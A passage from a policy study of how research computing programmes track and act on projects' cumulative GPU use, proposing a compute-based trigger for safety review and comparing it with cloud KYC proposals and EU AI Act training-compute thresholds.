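Another advantage of a three-year application is that the first panel sees the whole plan. INCITE expected its 2026 awards on Frontier and Aurora to be between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours each. A project at the top of that range for three years would receive 6 million, and the original reviewers would know that total in advance. However, INCITE grants multi-year awards only in exceptional cases. A team that wants to continue after its award ends has to compete again, and the review criteria don't require reviewers to add the earlier award to the new one. INCITE also doesn't track applications to other programmes, so its reviewers might not know that the same team had applied to ALCC.

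The DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* lets a project request at most 2 million node-hours on Frontier, a tenth of ALCC's time there, and 2 million on Aurora. ALCC does not review pre-proposals that ask for more. The cap is meant to spread the hours fairly among projects. It applies to each request separately, so a team that won the Frontier maximum three years in a row would receive 6 million node-hours without any panel having considered that total in advance.

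### Running past the award

Argonne's computing facility, ALCF, has an unusually explicit policy on overuse, which it calls overburn. Under its *Queue and Scheduling Policy*, an INCITE or ALCC project that has used its whole award can keep running large jobs (those using at least a fifth of the machine) in the regular queues until it reaches 125 percent of the award. This rule covers the first eleven months of the allocation year. Smaller jobs, and large ones past 125 percent, go to a low-priority backfill queue.

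Large jobs lose their normal priority at 125 percent, but that threshold is not a cap on use, and the policy gives no limit for backfill.

OLCF (2026), Oak Ridge's computing facility, lists an INCITE award of 550,000 node-hours on Aurora to Rama Ranganathan of the University of Chicago, for work on design guided by natural-language prompts. A project with that award could use 687,500 node-hours, 137,500 more than it was awarded, before its large jobs lost priority. Because each node has several GPUs, the extra alone would exceed the 180,000 GPU-hours that the invented project used in two years.

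Overburn also favours the jobs a safety reviewer would probably most want to know about, because training one very large AI model might occupy a fifth of a machine at once, while a series of small experiments would not.

A PI who wants still more overburn hours emails a short description of the work and its milestones, and the facility's scheduling committee, allocations committee and management consider the request. ALCF doesn't guarantee extra time and may favour projects that still have hours left, so a project that exhausts its award early in the year has the best chance of benefiting. ALCF's older notice, *INCITE Overburn Policy Active on Theta*, set a 110 percent limit for December on an earlier machine. INCITE's year ends in December, so under the current eleven-month rule the same jobs would go to backfill.

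Oak Ridge also lets projects continue after they exceed their allocation, but it lowers their priority or limits their jobs (Renaud, 2025, *OLCF Best Practices & New User Overview*). Instead of refunding lost hours, the centre can delay the loss of priority, which has the same effect. A project's records could therefore show use above 100 percent when the centre is only compensating it for lost hours.

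NERSC, DOE's computing centre in Berkeley, has an "Overrun" queue for projects that have used up their allocation, according to the 2024 rules in its *Allocation Reductions*.

Centres tolerate overuse because an idle machine costs nearly as much as a busy one. *The hard limit for how much computing time a project may use*, from Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre (NSC), gives this reason for letting projects on its Tetralith machine exceed their awards. NSC still caps use at 1.5 times the allocation, because low-priority projects used to start week-long jobs on quiet Sunday evenings and hold up everyone else on Monday. The cap applies to recent use, so a project could in principle run well above its award for a long time. Under NSC's *Scheduling policy and limits* for another machine, Berzelius, a project cannot schedule more than its monthly allocation of GPU-hours at once. This limits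 sudden bursts of work but not the total over several years.

The Ohio Supercomputer Center deducts a project's overuse from its next award. When a project's balance falls below zero, the centre blocks new jobs until the PI has a new proposal under review. The project can then run jobs until its negative balance reaches half its previous award or half its new request, whichever is smaller, when the centre blocks it again. For example, a project that had an award of 100,000 units and requests 60,000 more could go 30,000 units below zero during the review. If it did so and then received the full 60,000, it would have 30,000 left to use.

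Ohio therefore carries over only the usage above the award when a project renews, so a project that stayed within its awards for ten years would carry nothing over.

### Taking back unused time

DOE's programmes also reduce awards when projects use their hours too slowly. In OLCF's example, an INCITE project that has used only 50,000 of its 1 million core-hours by 1 May forfeits 30 percent of the remaining 950,000, or 285,000 core-hours. A project that has used less than a tenth of its award by 1 September can lose up to 75 percent of its balance. ALCF's *Pullback Policy* gives the same figures for INCITE as maximums, and ALCF decides each case in discussion with the PI.

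According to its page, ALCF requires ALCC projects to use half of their award within seven months. The DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information* describes a new scheme for the 2026 allocation year, which probably replaces that rule. The scheme schedules allocation reductions for 1 November 2026 and 1 March 2027. PIs receive a reminder two weeks before each date and can ask for an exemption.

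| Date | Share of the allocation used | Share of the unused balance removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2026 | Less than 10 percent | 25 percent |
| 1 November 2026 | 10 to 25 percent | 15 percent |
| 1 March 2027 | Less than 25 percent | 50 percent |
| 1 March 2027 | 25 to 50 percent | 25 percent |

Suppose a project has 1 million node-hours and has used 80,000 by November. It loses a quarter of the remaining 920,000, which reduces its allocation to 770,000. By March it has used a total of 210,000. That is 21 percent of the original allocation but 27 percent of the reduced one, and the DOE page doesn't specify which percentage applies. The project would lose 280,000 node-hours if usage is measured against the original allocation and 140,000 if it is measured against the reduced one.

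An award can therefore shrink after it is made. A count based on original awards would include 1 million node-hours for this project, although it could never have used that many. The reductions also give PIs a reason to run their jobs early, as Argonne's overburn policy does, so a project under these rules may approach a consumption threshold sooner than its PI had planned.

NERSC takes unused hours from a project and returns them to a reserve pool in the DOE office that supports it, where they can become another project's supplement. It does this because many projects fall behind early in the year while others run short. To get more time, the PI or a deputy fills in a form with the project, the type of processor, the number of node-hours and a justification, according to NERSC's *Requesting an Increase in Allocation*. An allocation manager reviews the request and provides the hours. The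 form doesn't include how much time the project has already used, though the manager can presumably look that up.

### Canada's threshold for peer review

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which runs the national clusters with regional partners, provides the most direct evidence that groups can pass a review threshold without a review. Its yearly competition awards compute after peer review, but only to groups that ask for at least 200 core-years or 25 RGU-years. An RGU, or reference GPU unit, adjusts for the large differences in speed between GPUs. The Alliance's *Allocations and compute scheduling* counts one common GPU, the 40-gigabyte A100, as 4 RGUs and the newer H100 as 12.2. The 25 RGU-year minimum is therefore about 55,000 GPU-hours on A100s, or about 18,000 on H100s.

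Groups that want less than this minimum can't enter the competition. Instead, they run jobs without a proposal whenever the machines have room. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) reports in its 2025 results that "many groups are able to reach (or even exceed)" the minimum in this way. These groups use as much compute as projects that had to pass a panel, but they never make a request that could be compared with a threshold.

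The Alliance doesn't say how many such groups there are or how often they reach the GPU minimum, which is probably harder to reach because GPUs are scarcer. It also doesn't treat this as a problem. It raised the minimum in 2024 mainly to receive fewer applications, and it advises groups without awards on how to use more compute, for instance by keeping jobs in the queue and accepting longer waits.

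Even for groups that win an award, the amount is a target average, and a group can exceed it when the machines have spare capacity. Its later jobs may then have lower priority for a while. The scheduler sets priorities using a running total in which past use decays with a fixed half-life. If the half-life were one week, 1,000 GPU-hours would count as 500 after a week and about 60 after four. This is a sensible way to share the machines, but after a few months the total would be almost useless for working out how much the group had used over its life.

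The Alliance also considers evidence of previous GPU use when it decides how much to award, because applicants tend to ask for more than they need. In 2025 it could provide only 31 percent of the GPU capacity groups requested, so a record of heavy use helps applicants. Some applications, including those in its Fast Track, receive a technical review but no new scientific review.

### The National AI Research Resource

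The NAIRR pilot is the most AI-focused programme here, since every project must have an AI component. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly light process. Research proposals can be no more than three pages long. At least two reviewers read each one, and larger or more complex requests get more reviewers. A committee with members from every resource provider then matches the project to a machine or service, and may change the amount. The PI has twelve months to use the resources and must report on progress.

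Researchers can also use a start-up option of up to three months on a single resource. The PI fills in a form, can attach one page, and gets a decision within two weeks. Dahan and colleagues encourage researchers to use this option to test their code before making a larger request. The larger proposal should include the test results as a basis for estimating needs, but the guidance contains no instruction for reviewers to add the two amounts.

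The task force that designed the NAIRR wanted its rules to allow supplements, but Dahan and colleagues describe no procedure for one. A PI who runs out of compute probably has to write a new proposal. According to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Allocations*, a PI can request an extension through the NAIRR pilot's ticketing system, and approval can depend on the project's scope and on whether the resource is available.

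Adding up a NAIRR project's compute would be awkward in any case, because PIs state their needs in GPU-hours, node-hours, credits, dollars or tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes), depending on the provider. If a group trained a model on a university machine and tested it through a company's paid service, the two amounts would have no common unit.

The permanent operations centre could make this easier. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, using an NSF award of $35 million over five years (SDSC, 2026). NSF wants the centre to coordinate the providers and run the national portal, and MeriTalk reports that it will also take over suitable functions from the pilot. With those duties, the centre would be well placed to keep one record for each project across all providers. The duties don't settle who will decide on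 supplements or whether a renewal will restart the count.

### Reviews on fixed dates

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that lends its own cluster to outside researchers, reviews projects three times a year, regardless of how much compute they have used. Under its published rules, a grantee with project access can use any number of GPU-hours. The reviews take place in about February, June and October, after the deadlines of major AI conferences, and PIs must provide an update on their research at each one to keep their access.

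A project can run for up to two of these four-month periods before it needs an extension. CAIS staff then consider the strength of the proposal and what the team has produced with the cluster so far. Staff must also approve any job longer than 48 hours. This gives them some notice of long training runs, although a team could do a long run without this approval by saving a partly trained model and continuing in a new job.

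Projects on the CAIS cluster must be approved in advance and must focus on the safety of machine learning, and work that improves the general abilities of AI systems is out of scope. Researchers who use the cluster for other purposes can lose their access. Every PI has to write three updates a year, so a project that drifted out of scope would have to describe its work within about four months, even if it had used very little compute. Reading these updates is manageable for a cluster with one narrow purpose, but it would be a lot of work for a programme as large as the NAIRR pilot.

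### Who acts on a project's total?

| Programme | Who approves extra compute | Is past use added to the request? | What a renewal resets | Can a project exceed its award? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS | ACCESS, subject to the machine's operator | Yes, under the same funding award | The full limit, under a new funding award | On some machines |
| NAIRR pilot | Unclear; probably the reviewers of a new proposal | Not in the guidance to applicants | Unclear | Unclear |
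| INCITE | INCITE's manager and the centre's director, if another programme has time to spare | No, but reviewers assess past progress | The yearly balance | Yes, mostly at lower priority |
| ALCC | At Argonne, two committees and management | No; the cap applies to each request | The yearly balance | Yes, at Argonne and Oak Ridge |
| NERSC | An allocation manager | The form doesn't ask for it | The yearly balance | Yes, in a separate queue |
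| Digital Research Alliance of Canada | Nobody; extra jobs run if there is room | No, but past GPU use affects the award | The yearly target | Yes |
| Ohio Supercomputer Center | An allocations committee | Only overuse, which reduces the new award | The balance, minus any debt | Yes, up to a limit |
| CAIS | Staff approve more time | No | The end date | There is no limit to exceed |

All of these programmes use schedulers that record jobs, so most could probably calculate a project's total compute use over its life. A few already produce something close to that figure. ALCF's *Project Reports* requires a final report on the entire allocation period, which can cover three years of an INCITE project. But for projects that end in December 2026, the report is due on 15 March 2027, after the team has used the compute.

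Far fewer programmes act on a project's total compute. ACCESS does so within a funding award, through its credit limits, and Ohio acts only on overuse. Canada and Sweden adjust a project's priority or block its jobs based on its recent use, and the DOE programmes consider how much of its current year's award a project has used. In each case the aim is to share the machine fairly or keep it busy.

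We found no programme that uses a project's lifetime consumption to trigger a safety review. The table doesn't cover EuroHPC, which runs shared supercomputers in Europe, or the UK's AI Research Resource, so either could be an exception. Where the programmes in the table have rules about harm, those rules apply to projects of every size. For example, OLCF bars information about the design or development of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons from its computers, and makes PIs responsible for knowing whether their projects generate any.

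## How would a trigger based on consumed compute work?

A cumulative trigger needs a running total of each project's compute and someone to act when the total gets too high. The scheduler, the software that decides when and where each job runs, already records most of the data needed. A programme would copy those records into a permanent ledger, compare each project's total with the threshold every day, and notify a reviewer as the project approached it.

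### From a job to a project's total

Many research clusters use Slurm, an open-source scheduler that the company SchedMD maintains. According to SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits*, Slurm can collect accounting information for every job and each step within it. Even a basic record includes the job's name, its user, the nodes it used, and its start and finish times.

Slurm links each job to a cluster, a user and an account. If a programme gives each project its own account, it can add up the compute used by the project's jobs. But a renewal may create a new account and leave the earlier jobs under the old one, so the ledger needs a permanent project number that covers both. Slurm also has a label, the wckey, that can group jobs from different accounts, but users specify it when they submit a job, so it is a weak basis for checking them.

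By default, Slurm tracks processors and memory but not GPUs. SchedMD's *slurm.conf*, the manual page for Slurm's main settings, shows how an administrator can turn on GPU tracking. If the administrator lists only particular GPU models and a job doesn't request a specific one, Slurm may record the wrong model. On a cluster with both A100s and H100s, that could make a job's total wrong by a factor of three at Canada's conversion rates.

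The usage that Slurm charges to an account can also differ from what the jobs consumed. According to SchedMD's *Resource Limits*, a centre can multiply the usage of some jobs by a factor, such as 2 to double it or 0 to charge nothing. If a centre set the factor to 0 at night to encourage people to run jobs on idle GPUs, a project could use 20,000 GPU-hours without adding to its charged total. The ledger should therefore calculate GPU-hours by multiplying the number of GPUs by the running time in each job record, whatever the centre charged.

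Each line of the ledger needs only a project number, a date, a machine, a GPU model and the GPU-hours used that day. Slurm's database can gather records from several clusters, as long as a user name refers to the same person on all of them. In a programme like ACCESS, where different institutions run the machines, it would probably be easier for each operator to send daily totals.

XDMoD, the reporting tool behind Simakov and colleagues' study of US allocations, already does part of this. It loads job records from schedulers such as Slurm into a database, and staff can chart usage by project, PI or field of science. An optional module adds performance data, such as how busy the processors were. A centre that has used XDMoD for years could probably look up most lifetime totals, but staff would still have to link each project's renewals and set up the warnings.

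### How a scheduler's count can lose its history

Slurm also keeps a usage count for enforcing limits. An administrator can cap the total GPU-minutes that an account's past, present and future jobs may use. This cap does not normally work as a lifetime limit, because the usage that Slurm compares with it decays over time, like the running totals on Canada's clusters. An administrator can also have that usage reset at regular intervals.

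The decay has a half-life, which one centre has set to 14 days, according to *GrpTRESMins and GrpTRESRaw usage*, a discussion on the Slurm users' mailing list. If a project steadily uses *u* GPU-hours a day and the half-life is *h* days, its decayed count levels off at about *u* × *h* ÷ ln 2. With a 14-day half-life, that is about 20 days' worth of use, so the count measures how fast the project has been using compute lately. At 1,000 GPU-hours a day, the count would level off near 20,000, although the project would use 365,000 in a year. To reach a threshold of 100,000 on this count, the project would have to keep about 206 GPUs running around the clock for many weeks.

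An administrator can turn the decay off by setting the half-life to zero, but Slurm also uses that setting to divide priority among users. A centre can instead define a set of rules for a project's jobs and mark it "NoDecay", which stops the decay only for usage under those rules and leaves everyone's priority adjusting as before.

Centres can use the same cap to manage yearly or monthly awards. In the support ticket *Bank Account Allocations, and Node-Based Accounting*, SchedMD suggests either resetting the values each month or raising the maximum whenever a project receives more. With decay off, raising the maximum preserves the history, so the invented project from earlier would end with a cap of 180,000 GPU-hours and a count of everything it had used. Monthly resets would leave only the current month's usage.

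The underlying job records last longer. Slurm keeps them indefinitely by default, but the database can become hard to manage, so SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf* has settings for deleting old entries. An administrator can, for example, delete individual job records after twelve months and keep summary totals for longer. Slurm archives deleted records only if the administrator turns archiving on. If a centre deleted both job records and summaries after two years without archiving them, nobody could reconstruct the early use of a project in its sixth year. A separate ledger of each project's daily totals avoids this, and a thousand projects on one machine would add only about 365,000 lines a year.

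### Proposals for commercial cloud providers

Cloud companies would face a similar counting problem if governments made them check their largest AI customers. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose identity checks on customers whose total compute crosses a threshold, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4. Many customers would state the full amount in their contract, but some would buy additional compute in stages. Egan and Heim want providers to monitor use continuously, with warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and to start the checks before a customer reaches it. A provider would cut off any customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks.

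Egan and Heim expect few customers to need the early warnings, because frontier training uses so much more compute than other work that most customers will either stay far below the threshold or exceed it from the start. This split seems less likely on a public cluster, where the threshold would probably be much lower and projects often grow through pilots, supplements and renewals. Early warnings may therefore be more useful there.

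They also point out that developing a model could take two to four times as much compute in total as its training run, because developers repeatedly refine their systems. By that estimate, a project that used 100,000 GPU-hours to develop one model would have used 25,000 to 50,000 of them for the training run.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods of "compute accounting", or estimating how much compute a provider's customer has used. The simpler method multiplies the hardware's peak speed by the time the customer had it and by an assumed utilisation rate. Billing records contain most of the information this requires. The other method uses measurements from the hardware, such as the activity of each chip's cores or its power draw. With either method, the customer's total is an upper bound on the compute used in any single training run, since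 the customer may have divided it among many smaller runs.

Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate the rate of use as well as the total, because a customer could train a model partway with one provider and continue with another, keeping the total at each below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100,000 GPU-hours and a project runs 512 GPUs for six days before moving to a different centre. The first centre would record 73,728 GPU-hours, but at that rate the project would have crossed the threshold on its ninth day.

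Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose audits of the cumulative compute that cloud providers supply to each customer. The US could allow foreign providers to buy advanced chips on condition that they limit how much compute they sell to certain customers, and the audits would check those limits. Providers would use this formula:

Compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

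For example, 64 GPUs, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40 percent utilisation for 50 hours (180,000 seconds), would perform 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 180,000 × 64 ≈ 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

If a provider can't measure utilisation, it can assume a default value or infer the compute from power use. The assumption matters because at 20 percent utilisation, the same run comes to only 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. A programme that sets its threshold in GPU-hours doesn't have to estimate utilisation, but it still needs to adjust for faster GPUs.

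Providers would add up each customer's jobs, check the total against the hours they billed, and report twice a year to the US export-control agency or to accredited auditors. Reports twice a year are too infrequent for a trigger. If the invented project started on 1 January and used a steady 7,500 GPU-hours a month, it would pass the 100,000 GPU-hour threshold around 10 February of its second year, but the report covering January to June of that year would arrive after it had used 135,000. With a daily ledger, the 80 percent warning would go out in November of the first year, more than eleven weeks before the project reached the threshold.

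Avellar and Grunewald describe several limitations of the audits. They consider them "relatively invasive" and suggest restricting them to heavy users in high-risk jurisdictions. The audits would depend on records that providers could falsify, and customers could avoid them by spreading work across several providers unless those providers shared information. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access, so there was no general limit for the audits to enforce. Some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of compute.

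Some of these problems are less serious for a public programme. A publicly funded centre has less reason to falsify its records, and the XSEDE data that Towns released already includes usage for each project. But the programme would still need to combine records. Ansari (2026) surveys ways to monitor AI compute in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and rates billing and chip-hour records as usable today, but notes that they don't extend across providers. A national programme could require its centres to send totals to one ledger, but the ledger still wouldn't include whatever a group ran on a commercial cloud.

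### What happens as a project reaches the threshold

Egan and Heim designed their cut-off for companies that buy large amounts of compute. A research programme needs a response that also works for a group with students, deadlines and queued jobs. The table applies one possible design to the linguist, assuming her programme granted the upgrade she requested when she had used 20,000 GPU-hours. The programme's threshold is 30,000 GPU-hours.

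| When | What happens | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 GPU-hours consumed (50 percent) | The PI and programme staff get a first warning | Egan and Heim |
| 24,000 consumed (80 percent) | They get a second warning, and the PI sends a one-page report | Warning from Egan and Heim; report suggested here |
| 30,000 consumed | The full review starts, and a bridging allowance lets jobs continue | Checks at the threshold from Egan and Heim; allowance suggested here |
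| 30 days later | The reviewer's decision is due | Suggested here |
| Up to 14 days after the decision | The PI can appeal | Suggested here |

The report would compare the group's current work with the purpose the programme approved. The PI would describe any changes, the largest model trained so far, who can use it and what the group plans to do next. Staff would attach monthly compute totals and a list of the largest jobs from the centre's records. Egan and Heim want cloud providers to look for similar signs of change, such as a customer buying more compute than its stated project should need. If the linguist is still working on speech recognition for the same languages, the review might take an afternoon. If her group has started to imitate particular speakers, the reviewer would want to know whether those speakers agreed and how the group will keep the model away from fraudsters.

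A warning at a fixed percentage may come too late for a fast project. At her usual pace of about 1,400 GPU-hours a month, the linguist would take more than four months to get from 80 percent to the threshold. If she started her large model on 128 GPUs, she would get there in 47 hours. The programme could therefore also send a warning whenever the remaining GPU-hours would last less than 30 days at the recent daily rate. It could check queued jobs too, because the most a job can use is the number of GPUs it requests multiplied by its time limit.

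The bridging allowance is extra compute that the project can use beyond the threshold while it waits for a decision. A reasonable amount would be the project's median monthly use over the past year, about 1,400 GPU-hours for the linguist. Her students could finish their ordinary experiments, but she couldn't use the allowance for a large new training run. The Ohio Supercomputer Center's limit on negative balances works similarly.

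Slurm could enforce the allowance if the linguist's usage cap were set to 31,400 GPU-hours and usage decay were turned off. By default, Slurm kills an account's running jobs when the account reaches its cap. With the "safe" option, Slurm starts a job only if it can finish within the cap, and then lets it run to the end. A week-long job on 128 GPUs could use 21,504 GPU-hours, more than the linguist has left, so Slurm wouldn't start it. If the linguist divided the run into day-long jobs of 3,072 GPU-hours each, three could run and the fourth would have to wait.

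Her total would then be 29,216, just below the threshold, so the trigger would not have fired. She couldn't continue the run, and nobody would be due to review the project. To avoid this, the programme should start the full review as soon as the cap holds back a job, even if the project hasn't reached the threshold.

The programme also needs a rule for reviewers who miss the 30-day decision deadline. A good rule would be to give the project another month's allowance and refer the case to the programme's director. Automatic approval would let some projects through without a review when there was a backlog, and stopping projects automatically would penalise the PI for someone else's delay. The reviewer could approve the project, approve it with conditions or refuse further compute. An approval should set the total at which the next review is due, because the count never resets and would otherwise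 stay above the threshold permanently.

The PI should receive written reasons for the decision, and someone who took no part in it should hear any appeal. The project could keep a small compute allowance during the appeal unless the reviewer had found a specific danger.

### Stopping work or reviewing it while it continues

Only a hard stop ensures that a project uses no GPU-hours beyond the threshold without a review. It also gives the PI a strong reason to send the report early. Customers training frontier models, as in Egan and Heim's proposal, could use an enormous amount of compute in a few more days, and companies of that size can plan for the checks.

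Most projects on a public cluster probably reach the threshold through ordinary growth, so stopping them all would delay a lot of harmless work. It could also waste compute. If a centre killed a job on 128 GPUs ten hours after it last saved its progress, the project would lose 1,280 GPU-hours. PIs would also have more reason to split their projects or move to another machine.

A capped allowance is a small concession by comparison. The linguist's 1,400 GPU-hours would take her less than 5 percent past the threshold, which is unlikely to make her models much more capable. If 30,000 GPU-hours were enough to build a dangerous model, she might already have built one. In that case the reviewer should ask who can get access to it, because stopping her jobs would not affect a model she had already trained.

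It therefore makes sense to let work continue by default and suspend a project only when the reviewer has a specific concern, such as a purpose the programme never approved. To suspend one, staff would have to act on its jobs directly, because lowering a limit in Slurm does not cancel jobs that are already running. They could cancel them individually or delete the project's entry in the accounting database, which, according to SchedMD, immediately cancels its running and waiting jobs.

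### What the ledger reveals about researchers

Patterns of use in the ledger can reveal something about a group's research, even though the ledger contains no code or data. A rival might infer from a sudden month of heavy GPU use that the group is training a large model before a conference deadline. The underlying job records include user names, working hours and job names, and the job names may describe the work. Every user can see all of this in Slurm's database unless an administrator restricts access. The ledger needs only project totals, so few people should have access to the detailed records.

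Slurm can also store each job's launch script and environment variables, if an administrator chooses. Scripts can contain commands and file names, and environment variables sometimes contain passwords or access keys. This is far more than a compute count needs. According to Ole's *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*, version 26.05 of Slurm lets a centre delete the scripts and variables separately from its job records. A centre could therefore keep its usage history for many years and remove the scripts after a few weeks.

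A GPU-hour total doesn't show what the compute was for. Heim and colleagues report that automated classifiers have reached 95 percent accuracy at telling apart AI workloads across ten model designs, using technical measurements from the machine. But researchers mostly tested them on jobs they had run themselves, under more uniform conditions than a real cluster would have. A 5 percent error rate would mean 500 mistakes a month on a cluster that runs 10,000 jobs a month. Even a perfect classifier could identify the type of model but not whether someone meant to use it for fraud.

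A provider currently needs access to the customer's code or data to check details such as the training data. Heim and colleagues hope that secure hardware will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but the methods still need testing in everyday use. For now, the reviewer would have to rely mostly on the PI's report. The reviewer could use the ledger to catch a PI who falsely claimed to have run only small experiments, but not one who gave the right amount of compute and lied about its purpose.

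## Whose compute should be added together?

To keep a running total, a programme has to decide which jobs to count together. It could group them by allocation number, funding grant, PI, research group or AI model. The totals can differ widely, even for one small lab.

Suppose two PIs in the same university lab, Mora and Lind, are developing a language model that writes scientific code. Mora trains it first, under grant A, and her renewal gets a new allocation number. Lind then continues training the saved model under grant B. While training the model, Mora also runs unrelated climate simulations under grant C. The programme's threshold is 100,000 GPU-hours.

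| Allocation | Grant | PI | Work | GPU-hours used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Mora | Training the model | 30,000 |
| 2 (renewal of 1) | A | Mora | Training the model | 30,000 |
| 3 | B | Lind | Continuing to train the same model | 70,000 |
| 4 | C | Mora | Climate simulations | 60,000 |

The model has had 130,000 GPU-hours of training, so a safety reviewer should look at it. The simulations should not affect that decision.

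| What the programme adds up | Totals in GPU-hours | Does any total pass 100,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation number | 30,000, 30,000, 70,000 and 60,000 | No |
| Funding grant | 60,000 (A), 70,000 (B) and 60,000 (C) | No |
| PI | 120,000 (Mora) and 70,000 (Lind) | Yes, but half of Mora's total is simulation |
| Research group | 190,000 | Yes, but nearly a third is simulation |
| AI model | 130,000 | Yes |

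### Allocation numbers and grants

The allocation number is the easiest unit to count because the scheduler already charges each job to an account. But it separates a project from its own renewal unless the programme keeps a permanent project number. Even then, Mora's training would total 60,000 GPU-hours, and Lind's 70,000 would be counted under a different project. An allocation number can also combine unrelated work, such as when a PI puts a model and a set of simulations in one project.

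Counting by grant, as ACCESS does, adds together all the compute used under one award. This suits merit review better than safety review, because a large grant can cover several unrelated studies. If Mora had run her simulations under grant A, that grant's total would have been 120,000 GPU-hours, but the reviewer would have found a model trained for only 60,000 GPU-hours. Counting by grant also splits a model's total if work on it continues after the grant ends. To count this way, the programme needs an award number with every request and a fallback for projects without a grant.

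### PIs and research groups

A count by PI includes Mora's compute from all her grants, but it also includes her simulations. Her total passes 100,000 GPU-hours before more than 60,000 have gone to the model. The reviewer would probably let her continue. Lind's 70,000 hours would then count toward a separate total that never reaches the threshold, so nobody would review the model at its full size.

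A PI who runs an online service for other scientists could pass the threshold entirely through those scientists' work. The data is fairly simple, since the programme needs only to identify each PI reliably across all its centres and record any changes. A group can easily avoid the count by naming a different member as PI on its next request.

Counting by research group catches that move. It also puts large labs at a disadvantage, since an institute with thirty scientists could always be above the threshold without training anything large. Groups also rarely have clear boundaries. For example, Lind might have a joint appointment, or move to another department and take the model with her.

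The programme could ask PIs to list their collaborators, or it could link projects whose jobs come from many of the same users. Linking projects this way relies on the detailed job records that few people should see, so staff could run the comparison every few months and store only the links. If the lab trained the model partly on a commercial cloud, the cluster's counts would not include that part, although a high rate of use might be a sign of it.

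### The model as the unit

Only counting by model gives 130,000 GPU-hours, the relevant amount for checking what the model can do. This count stays the same if the grant or PI changes, and it excludes the simulations.

The scheduler doesn't record which model a job is training, so the programme would have to ask PIs. A PI could register a model when training starts, and every later request could include the question "Does this project continue a model that another project has trained?" Lind would presumably answer yes, since she has nothing to hide, and staff would add her hours to Mora's. A PI who wanted to avoid review could answer no, so staff could also use group totals to find labs with heavy GPU use and no registered model of matching size, and ask them about it.

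Counting compute by model can still combine work that may need quite different reviews, such as when one lab adapts a shared model to summarise medical notes and another adapts it to write dialogue for games. It can also miss a large total. If a group trains ten similar models with 20,000 GPU-hours each, it uses 200,000 in all, but none of the models comes near the threshold. This may be acceptable for a safety review, since ten small models don't have the abilities of one large one, but it isn't for merit review, because an inefficient program wastes the same machine time however many models it produces.

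### How the law counts a model's compute

The EU's AI Act already counts compute per model. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a US law journal article, estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long stage in which a model learns from a broad range of data. The EU also counts compute used for fine-tuning, which is further training for particular tasks or behaviour, and for generating artificial training data.

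The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a large pre-training run and any later development by the same provider, even after release, as part of one model. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under this definition, Mora's and Lind's work would count as development of the same model if the university were the provider. Providers must estimate total compute before the pre-training run and, if the estimate is below the threshold, keep monitoring their actual and expected compute use. This resembles a projected-total trigger with a cumulative trigger as a backstop.

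The guidelines use a different test when another organisation modifies the model. As a rule, the modifier becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model in the high-risk class and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the one-third threshold as high and says most fine-tuning will not reach it.

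If Lind worked at another university, she would become the provider, because her 70,000 GPU-hours are well over a third of Mora's 60,000. Her count would include Mora's hours, because the guidelines add the compute used to produce any weights (or parameters, the numbers a model learns in training) that a developer builds on. But if five universities each added 15,000 GPU-hours in turn, the model would reach 135,000 without any of them exceeding a third of the original 60,000. The guidelines have no explicit rule for adding up such a series, and a request-based trigger has the same weakness.

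In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler sum for models that different providers train in turn. They would add the compute used in the original and later training and compare the total with the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ is above the EU threshold. But under the one-third test, the second company would normally have no duties as a provider, since it added only 22 percent of the original compute.

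Erben and colleagues also propose counting, by default, all computation that contributes directly to updates of the final model's parameters. This includes computation that prepares training material specifically for the model in its current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and only about 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from it. A programme that counted only the learning steps would miss more than 99 percent of this compute.

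The study and the guidelines both leave out failed experiments that contribute nothing to the final model. If a third of the lab's 130,000 GPU-hours had gone to discarded runs, the count would fall to about 87,000, below the threshold. A public programme should probably include those runs, because otherwise a PI could lower the total by describing runs as failures, and staff would struggle to verify this.

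Combined models also need a rule. Suppose two groups start from a model that took 60,000 GPU-hours, spend 20,000 each on their own versions, and then merge the two. Erben and colleagues would count the shared 60,000 once, for a total of 100,000 rather than 160,000. If a developer assembled one model from ten existing models of 10²⁵ FLOP each, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, 10²⁵, though they admit that this could let a developer hide compute. Under the guidelines, the developer would apparently add all ten, which gives 10²⁶.

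California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a covered model as a new one if fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. That limit was a fixed amount, unlike the EU's one-third share. The state's later law, SB 53, counts the compute used for subsequent fine-tuning.

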